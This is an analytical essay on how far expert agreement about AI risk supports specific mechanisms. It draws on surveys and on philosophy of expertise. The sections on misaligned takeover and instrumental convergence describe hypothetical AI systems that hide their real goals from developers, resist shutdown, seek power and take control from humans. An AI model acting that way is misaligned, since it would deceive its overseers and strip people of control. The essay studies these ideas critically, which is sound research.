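# What expert agreement about AI shows about specific AI risk mechanisms

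## General and specific claims about AI risk

Computer scientists have long asked whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the question back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The question has recently reached a much wider public. Well-known researchers have signed statements about the risk of human extinction, and surveys have asked thousands of people in the field how likely a very bad outcome is. People usually summarize these statements and surveys by saying that experts agree about AI risk.

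Many experts agree that AI will matter enormously and that its dangers are worth working on. They agree much less about how a catastrophe would happen, so it is hard to know how far their agreement on the general claims supports any specific account of what would go wrong.

A general claim, such as "AI could cause a catastrophe", is about AI's importance or danger but includes no causal route. A mechanism is a step-by-step causal account of how AI would lead to a catastrophe. A threat model is a mechanism detailed enough to specify who or what does the harm, by what means and under which conditions. "AI will help someone build a weapon that kills most people" is the beginning of a mechanism. A threat model would also have to specify whether that someone is a state or a lone individual, what the AI contributes that they could not get elsewhere, and which safeguards have to fail.

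### Five claims

People describe all of the following claims as agreement about AI risk. The claims are listed from weakest to strongest, each with an example of what someone who holds it might say.

1. AI will be transformative, meaning that it will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. "By the end of the century AI will have changed work and daily life as much as steam power and factories did."
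2. The risks of AI deserve attention, meaning that people should spend effort on studying and reducing them. "Governments should pay for research into the dangers of advanced AI."
3. An existential catastrophe from AI has a non-negligible probability. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, and a probability is non-negligible if it is high enough to affect what people ought to do. "There is at least a one in a hundred chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something as bad."
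4. A class of threat is a likely source of catastrophe. The usual classes are misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) and concentration of power in few hands. "If AI causes a catastrophe, it will probably be because people used it as a weapon."
5. A particular mechanism would operate. "AI systems that manage large parts of the economy will hide their real goals from their developers, gather resources, and then take control from humans."

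These claims are ordered roughly by how much they commit a speaker to, but someone who accepts a stronger claim may not accept all the weaker ones. For example, a person who expects AI to be an ordinary technology may still want its risks studied. Saying that a risk deserves attention also implies little about its probability, because the size of the possible loss can be reason enough. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats even a 1% chance of extinction as worth taking very seriously.

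The claims about transformation, attention and probability are all general. A class of threat is more specific than these claims but less specific than a mechanism, and it is easy to infer too much from it. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and everyday failures such as made-up facts and faulty code. An expert who says malfunctions worry her most may be thinking of unreliable software in hospitals. Loss of control is also a broad category, since Bengio and colleagues allow that a person might deliberately direct a system to escape control, out of malice or because he thinks it ought to be free.

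### Misaligned takeover, step by step

The mechanism that has received the most detailed treatment is misaligned takeover, the threat model in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and take control from humans. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six premises about the years up to 2070, each one conditional on those before it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reduces the core to misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe, with some preconditions. In five steps the chain looks like this:

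1. Developers build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. The systems make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what power over people would allow them to do.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their developers did not intend, and someone deploys them anyway because they look good enough to use.
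3. Those systems try to gain and keep power over people as a means to their goals.
4. The attempts succeed, singly or together, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control of its future.
5. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still reject any step in this chain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose view 80,000 Hours discuss as an objection, reject the first step because they expect AI systems to remain tools under human control, not to become planning agents that take over the work. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that unintended goals will occur but doubts that they will be bad enough. He gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but no reason for fear. The chain requires systems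 that would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of their goals. Some sceptics cited by Bengio and colleagues think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets far. A few people reject the last step because they think AI systems might be worthy successors to humanity. All of these people, except perhaps the last group, could consistently be very worried about engineered pandemics or automated dictatorship.

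Carlsmith calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and notes that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other routes to existential catastrophe. The chain itself can also play out in different ways. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on AI that rapidly improves itself, or on a single actor that comes to dominate the world. 80,000 Hours describes three ways the takeover might happen: one extremely intelligent system acts alone, a vast number of copies of a roughly human-level system coordinate, or a variety of different systems collude. Two people could endorse all five steps and still expect quite different events, with different warning signs.

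### Instrumental convergence

The standard explanation for why an AI system with unintended goals would seek power over people is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. An AI system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, and if the system has more money and computing power.

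The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the thesis in 2012. Thorstad finds a hidden inference in that statement and separates three claims, each stronger than the last. Goal Realization holds that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim is strong enough to complete the argument, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

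Several researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics, and most of their theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In that model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. The power of a state is, roughly, the value of the best future the agent can reach from it, averaged over the rewards the agent might have. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. Shuffling any assignment of rewards among the states produces at least as many assignments that favour an action that keeps a larger set of futures open as assignments that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues take this to show that agents will tend to avoid being switched off, and conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

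Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A count of shuffles is informative about a real system only if its training could easily have produced the shuffled goals instead, and the model leaves training out. He adds that power in Turner's sense means only being well placed to reach one's goals, which an agent devoted to saving the whales would also want. These are good objections to the theorem as a proof of takeover, but they do not show that takeover is unlikely, which depends on what goals training produces. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. He argues that it predicts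 more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the strength of the power-seeking step depends on the earlier assumptions about capability.

A researcher can put a number on the chance of human extinction without having a view on any of this.

### The inference and its mirror image

People who cite expert agreement in support of a mechanism rely on an argument of roughly this form:

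1. Experts agree on a general claim, for instance that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Agreement among experts is good evidence.
3. Therefore a specific mechanism, for instance misaligned takeover, is credible.

The argument can fail even if both premises are true, because the experts' agreement is evidence for the claim they agreed on, and they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

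Sceptics sometimes run the argument in the other direction:

1. Experts do not agree on a mechanism.
2. Without such agreement, expert opinion gives no support to the idea that AI is dangerous.
3. Therefore it is reasonable to dismiss the general worry.

This can fail because a catastrophe might happen in more than one way, so experts who reject each other's accounts may all have reason to expect one. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control, and they trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some of those experts nevertheless think the risk is likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be, so the disagreement does not amount to a consensus that there is nothing to fear.

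Writers rarely spell out the inference from a general claim about AI risk to a specific one. They usually imply it by listing evidence for the general claim under a question about the specific one. In their guide, 80,000 Hours ask how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI is. Their evidence includes a 2023 statement whose signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and a survey that asked researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Neither the statement nor that survey question mentions power-seeking. 80,000 Hours do stress their uncertainty, and they begin the list with estimates that do concern power-seeking, from people who had reviewed Carlsmith's argument. But they present all the entries as answers to the same question.

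A clearer example is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI and surveys AI researchers. The paper gives a short summary of each argument alongside selected counterarguments.

| Argument | Route to catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with goals at odds with human welfare gain the power to achieve them |
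| Second species | AI comes to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to more competent AI systems |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to steer them |
| Human non-alignment | AI empowers some people to build a future that others find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies |
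| Powerful black boxes | Powerful systems that nobody understands have unwanted effects |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms all sides |
| Large impacts | None: large impacts in general raise the chance of large risks |
| Expert opinion | None |

The argument from expert opinion is that the people best placed to judge the risk include AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and relevant social scientists, and that the median members of these groups often put a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%, on human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. AI Impacts notes as a counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, to its knowledge, has shown such skill for speculative events more than five years ahead.

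That counterargument is about whether the experts are reliable. Even if they are, their estimates don't show which risk mechanism is more likely. The argument from human non-alignment can work with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, whereas competent non-aligned agents are dangerous because they don't do what their owners want. A 5% median is compatible with either mechanism, and with experts being evenly divided between them. So expert opinion gives even a reader who finds it persuasive no reason to move from the bottom of the table to the top row in particular.

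AI Impacts seems to have been unsure where to put expert opinion. A June 2024 draft of its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* said that it contained no evidence from opinion, but by August the list included expert opinion. Another AI Impacts page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, groups most of its arguments by scenario and lists expert opinion separately, together with large impacts, as general evidence that "doesn't point to specific scenarios". This arrangement is better because a single list of ten makes expert opinion look like one more independent reason. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often do not rest on independent evidence, and the experts may well have based their probabilities on some of the other nine arguments.

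## When agreement among experts is evidence

Most people who want to know whether AI will transform society cannot work it out themselves. They have never trained a large model or studied how earlier technologies spread, and they would struggle to judge which published forecasts are well argued. They can find out what experts think, but how much they learn from that depends on what the experts know and how so many of them came to agree.

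### Relying on people who know more

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reason is that the expert has carried out the long, systematic inquiry that the question requires. She does not need to know what he found, and she might not understand it if he told her. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, but he thinks it is rational to believe the theory.

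Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because no one has time to check more than a few of them properly. A layperson can raise an objection with experts, but only the experts can tell whether it is a good one, and the layperson may have to accept their verdict even if the objection still seems good. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

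Logic textbooks list the appeal to authority as a fallacy, but this account helps separate bad appeals from good ones. A famous physicist who recommends a diet is outside his field and probably has no better reasons than anyone else. A stranger who calls himself an expert may have excellent reasons, but his confidence is not evidence that he does. A layperson can also reasonably refuse to defer to a real expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is yielding to pressure from others in his field. Hardwig thinks such accusations matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments directly. Even a trustworthy expert's word is not proof, since a layperson can have good reasons to believe something false.

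Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. He expects experts to be more accurate than laypeople on questions that sustained inquiry can settle and that can't be settled without it. He adds that if one person relies on a second, who relies on a third, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse easily meets these conditions. It is less clear that anyone has evidence of that quality for the claim that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers know a great deal about current systems, but they have to extrapolate from them. So a layperson has a strong reason to defer to them about what AI systems can do today and a weaker one about what society will look like in fifty years.

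Hardwig thought that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) rejects this but keeps Hardwig's point that experts depend on one another. If Almassi is right, we can ask how strong the evidence from one expert is and how much a second expert adds.

### Five ways to judge an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice with no usable opinions of his own on a subject could choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice can use the same list to decide how far to trust experts who agree,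 though some of it is hard to apply to forecasts of unprecedented events.

A novice usually cannot judge an expert's arguments directly, because he does not know whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that he can sometimes judge them indirectly. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, she probably knows more. This method can mislead, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. Many arguments about the future of AI use little technical vocabulary, so they are easier to follow than most scientific arguments, but a novice who understands every sentence may still be unable to tell how strongly a ten-year trend supports a forecast about the next fifty years.

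Surveys have asked thousands of researchers about the future of AI, so we also have evidence of whether other experts agree. We have their credentials too, which Goldman treats as another form of agreement. Established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that the authorities regard as fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone understands machine learning. No comparable institution certifies people in forecasting large changes in society, and who counts as an expert on AI risk is a separate question.

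Information about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can look up who pays a forecaster as easily as who pays a cancer researcher. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to notice. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, and a novice will not discover this by comparing them with one another.

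Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes check them without already knowing the answers, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such answers right must have some special knowledge, particularly when there are so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

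Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting transformations by AI, because such a transformation would be unprecedented. The industrial revolution is one of very few events that resemble one. A correct forecast of human extinction could never become part of a track record, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster. A novice can check how well people have predicted smaller developments, such as when an AI system would pass a certain test, but skill at those predictions may not carry over to larger and more distant ones.

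The loss also weakens some of the other evidence. On Goldman's account, a novice who has verified the records of a few experts can extend his trust to people those experts trained or vouched for, which helps justify relying on how many members of a larger group agree. If nobody in the group has a record on the kind of question at issue, the novice has less reason to think its members are better than chance.

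### How much numbers can add

The case for counting heads goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where exactly one answer is correct. Each member must have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* must be above one half. The votes must also be independent once the correct answer is fixed, so that learning that one member made a mistake does not make it any more likely that another did. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty. For an odd number *n* of members it is

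P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. The table gives some results.

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | All copy one judge who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

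A large group does much better than a single judge because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. On average, about 61 of the 101 judges will be right, so the majority is wrong only if an unusually large number err at once. If judges are slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the available evidence is misleading, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, as the third column shows.

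Most real groups fall between complete independence and complete copying. If 110 experts belong to 11 equal-sized schools of thought and everyone in a school follows its leader, the majority is right about 75% of the time, the same as for 11 independent experts. Or suppose there is a 50% chance that all the experts adopt the view of one influential paper, which is right 60% of the time, and a 50% chance that they judge independently. The majority then can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many experts join the group.

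The philosopher Boaz Miller observes in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that such theorems are hard to apply to real cases, because it is difficult to tell when people are independent and better than chance. For the claim that AI will be transformative, there is no set of similar questions with known answers from which to estimate *p*. The theorem shows how strong the evidence from agreement could be under ideal conditions, and how quickly that strength disappears when people copy each other.

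### Whether copied opinions count

Goldman gives two examples in which agreement seems to add no evidence. A guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, so a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. A rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

He supports the examples with a Bayesian argument. Suppose a novice learns that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. He should ask how much more likely their beliefs would be if H were true than if it were false, and that ratio is the product of two parts:

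[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)].

The first part is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the second part equals one and Y adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate does not depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

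Y's agreement can add evidence even if she is not completely independent of X. She may have run her own experiment, or she may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections X had missed, and agreed only after finding that the objections failed. In both cases she might have avoided X's mistake if X had made one. Goldman expects scientists to be critical enough of each other to have some of this independence, but he also thinks it is extremely common for two people in the same field to have learned from the same third person.

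Some philosophers think Goldman goes too far. David Coady's "When Experts Disagree" (2006) denies that agreement without independence is always worthless and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Goldman's own formula supports part of the case against him. Suppose a novice thinks X is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a pretender, who is right half the time. If the novice is undecided about H and hears that X believes it, his probability for H should rise from 50% to 70%. Y then says that she believes H too, purely because X does. She has not looked at the evidence, but she is a fair judge of people, and she follows 80% of real experts and only 20% of pretenders. Although she copied her answer, her agreement should raise the novice's probability to about 82%, because it is a sign that X is a real expert.

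Jennifer Lackey argued in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013) that someone who takes another person's word may still have checked that the person is reliable, stayed alert for reasons to doubt them, and accepted responsibility for the belief. A follower who did none of this would hardly count as a second expert.

These replies are right that dependence does not always reduce the value of an opinion to zero, but they do much less to restore the large numbers in Condorcet's table. Y's agreement helps only as long as the novice is unsure about X, and a third person who believes H because Y does would add nothing to it. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each person sensibly follows earlier people and stops using her own knowledge, so the agreement of a great many people may rest on the judgment of the first two or three.

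Miller instead objects that a large group can divide up the work and reach a better result than isolated individuals, even though its members depend on each other. Hardwig's example of the physicists shows how this is compatible with Goldman's formula. Their paper is more trustworthy than anything one of them could have produced alone, but a novice should count it as one strong piece of evidence, not as 99 confirmations because it has 99 signatures.

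If experts simply trusted each other, asking more than one of them would add little. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, because those who do so can be more useful to the laypeople who, on Hardwig's view, ought to defer to them.

### Explaining a consensus

Tracing how each expert reached her opinion is rarely possible, so Miller proposes asking what best explains the agreement of the whole group. The experts may share knowledge, or they may all be right by luck, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. Misleading evidence or a common prejudice may have led them all to the same mistake. They may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, a panel of leading geneticists issued a joint report on radiation for the US National Academy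 of Sciences that hid major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions:

1. Social calibration. The experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
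2. Apparent consilience of evidence. Several different lines of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. Social diversity. The people who agree differ in their backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo is an example of poor calibration. According to one account that Miller cites, the delegates could agree on a document partly because it let them interpret phrases such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" in their own ways.

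The second condition grew out of a dispute about whether diversity is enough. Aviezer Tucker's *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003) argued that shared knowledge best explains a group's agreement when the group is large, uncoerced, and has no common bias or interest that could explain it. Miller replies with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused them. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking, and would have lost business if a single course of antibiotics could cure the disease. These influences had little to do with each other, but they all favoured the same false belief. In 1984 Barry Marshall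 tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics.

For a consensus to indicate knowledge, the people behind it must be varied as well as their evidence. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies, chemical analysis of smoke and other research that all seems sound. Tobacco companies then turn out to have helped pay for every study. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

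A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct, and individual experts may have excellent reasons for their view. But Miller argues that their agreement then gives an outsider no additional reason to believe the claim.

### Disagreement on neighbouring questions

In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), Dellsén argues that when experts agree on one theory, their disagreement about other theories in the same field can be a reason to trust the one they agree on, though people often take such disagreement as a reason to distrust everything the experts say. For example, almost all climate scientists accepted that human activity was warming the planet while they argued about whether warming had recently paused.

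Dellsén compares two explanations of such a consensus. Either the experts examined the evidence critically and found it overwhelming, or they followed their colleagues or some authority. Both explain the agreement equally well. But if climate scientists tended to follow the crowd, they would probably have done so about the pause as well. The second explanation would therefore need some special circumstance that prevented a crowd from forming on that question, which makes it more complicated and so less attractive.

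Dellsén also puts the argument in Bayesian terms. Disagreement on other questions strengthens the case for the consensus theory if and only if experts are more likely to disagree on those questions when their consensus is justified than when it is not. He thinks this is usually so, because a field that accepts one unjustified theory probably accepts theories too easily and will have agreed on many others. The effect may be small, and it is only one consideration among several. The other questions must also be close to the original one, so physicists' disagreements about the existence of God don't make their agreement about electrons stronger evidence.

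About 97% of climate scientists endorse the theory that humans are partly responsible for global warming, and in *Consensus versus Unanimity* Dellsén asks what a layperson should make of the few who do not. A calculation by Miller suggests that their dissent need not be worrying. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of believing a claim, all 100 will believe it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 of them will do so about 99% of the time. One would therefore expect a little dissent from competent people who think for themselves. Complete unanimity would be more suspicious, because it might mean that dissenters are afraid to speak.

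### Agreement that AI will be transformative

The word "transformative" allows the kind of agreement that the delegates reached in Cairo. One researcher may picture office work changing slowly over a century, and another may picture machines replacing nearly all human labour within ten years, but both can call AI transformative. Their agreement is then evidence only that the effects of AI will eventually be very large, because that is all their two pictures have in common.

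Many AI researchers also base their expectations on the same evidence, such as the performance of a few leading systems, published test scores and the growth of computing power. If the test scores exaggerate how useful the systems will be in ordinary workplaces, everyone who relies on them will be misled in the same direction. A survey of several thousand researchers may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of Condorcet's independent judges, though nobody knows how much smaller. Agreement from people who use other evidence would add more. An economist who expected AI to transform the economy after studying how factories adopted electricity could be wrong, but probably not for the same reason as an engineer who had studied test scores.

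AI researchers also have similar incentives. Their salaries, grants and reputations benefit if people believe that AI will be enormously important. This is the field-wide bias that Goldman considers hard for outsiders to detect, and it makes the claim that AI will be transformative resemble Miller's smoking example. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has shown that the incentives produced the belief. Some researchers may have entered the field because they already expected AI to matter. But that would also make the group less diverse, since people who expected little from AI would have chosen other careers. A consensus that included well-informed people with nothing to gain from AI would be much better evidence.

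Dellsén's argument counts in favour of the researchers. They disagree about many neighbouring questions, including how soon the most capable systems will arrive and how likely people are to lose control of them, so they evidently don't just believe whatever their leaders say. But a shared interest could produce the same pattern. Researchers all benefit if AI seems important, but they do not all benefit from one particular view about when the most capable systems will arrive or whether they can escape control. We already know about this interest, so including it barely complicates the explanation. The disagreements are therefore good evidence against general conformity but weaker evidence against a bias on this one question.

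Expert opinion about AI has also changed quickly. In surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016 and 2022, researchers' combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2060. In its 2023 survey, the date was 2047. A layperson who had sensibly adopted the experts' date in 2022 would have had to bring it forward by thirteen years little more than a year later. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, in November 2022. Researchers who changed their minds because they had learned something are better guides than people who never reconsider. But if thousands of them revised their forecasts after the same few products appeared, their new agreement is hardly thousands of independent judgments.

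The expected date changed, and a researcher could revise it without ever having doubted that AI would eventually be transformative. Expert agreement therefore gives a layperson better grounds for expecting a transformation at some point than for expecting it in any particular decade.

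## Who counts as an expert on a risk mechanism

Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the question. A researcher who has designed neural networks for twenty years may know no more than a layperson about whether hostile AI systems could defeat an army, though a newspaper would call her an AI expert on either subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who observes that AI researchers usually specialize in one branch of the field, such as computer vision. Mastering that branch does not make them experts on AI safety, just as writing software does not make someone an expert on cybersecurity.

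Misaligned takeover raises several questions at once, so a person can be an expert on part of it and a layperson about the rest.

### Which training bears on which step

| Step of misaligned takeover | Training that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | Machine learning, and knowledge of the tasks themselves |
| Some systems have unintended goals, and someone deploys them anyway | Alignment research for the goals, economics and political science for the deployment |
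| Those systems try to gain power over people | Alignment research and philosophy |
| They succeed | Security, military studies and political science |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | Mainly ethics |

Machine learning researchers build the systems, so they are the best people to ask whether future systems will be able to make and carry out long plans. They know less about whether such a system would outdo the best generals or diplomats, because that also depends on what good generals and diplomats do. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so their work bears most directly on which goals training produces and whether those goals would lead a system to seek power. But they may not know whether a company would release a system after they found a dangerous goal in it. That depends on competition, the law and what the company would lose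 by waiting, which economists and political scientists study. Security specialists know how intruders get into computer networks and how defenders catch them, and political scientists know why some coups succeed and others fail.

Forecasters are skilled at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, which few of the other specialists have trained to do. But forecasters have no special knowledge of any one step in a risk mechanism.

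A specialist in one step of the chain can use that knowledge to set a maximum probability for takeover, but not a minimum above zero. Takeover requires every step, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of any single step given the ones before it. Suppose a security specialist has good reason to think that highly capable AI systems that tried to take control would succeed only 1% of the time. She can conclude that the chance of misaligned takeover is at most 1%, even if she knows nothing about how developers train AI systems. An alignment researcher who is certain that such systems would try to take control can't set a minimum, because the attempts might always fail.

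However, the security specialist's estimate has to be about the systems in the chain, which plan and persuade better than any human. Her experience is with human intruders and existing software, and if she bases her 1% on ordinary break-ins, she has answered an easier question.

Nobody has all of this training, so anyone who gives a probability for the whole chain has to rely on other people for parts of it, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on each other.

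### Field's survey of AI researchers

Field surveyed AI experts to learn why they disagree so much about catastrophic risk. About 1,090 people received the survey by email, and 111 responded. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey. Field looked for people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one peer-reviewed paper.

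About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. There were probably only seven or eight safety researchers, because these percentages fit a total of 86 answers better than 111, and that group's average scores are all multiples of one-seventh.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field derived the statements from common objections in 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, conducted with AI experts. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

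| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety average | Academic average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
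| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Someone could truthfully cite the 77% as a consensus among AI experts that catastrophic risks deserve researchers' concern. But 43% said that people generally overstate those risks, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but the overlap means that the 77% includes many people who would reject the more alarming accounts of what AI might do.

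Agreement was much weaker on the statements that bear on takeover. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge", and about a third thought that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Even those who agreed with the first statement were not quite endorsing instrumental convergence, according to which a system would protect itself as a means to some other goal.

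The safety researchers were only slightly more confident than the academics that these drives would emerge, but the two sides differed far more about whether people could always turn the systems off. If so small a group is any guide, they disagree more about whether humans could stop AI systems than about whether the systems will develop these drives. Stopping them is partly a matter of security and politics, and neither side's training gives it much of an advantage in those fields.

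Field finds two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation drives and to think that researchers should be concerned. These clusters come from correlations between answers, so individual respondents may not fit either one.

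Respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is wrong. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more. Specialist machine learning terms were only somewhat better known. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Again assuming that the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected self-preservation drives even though they had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

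People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Field also reports that 29% of those who knew the term well or fairly well thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others.

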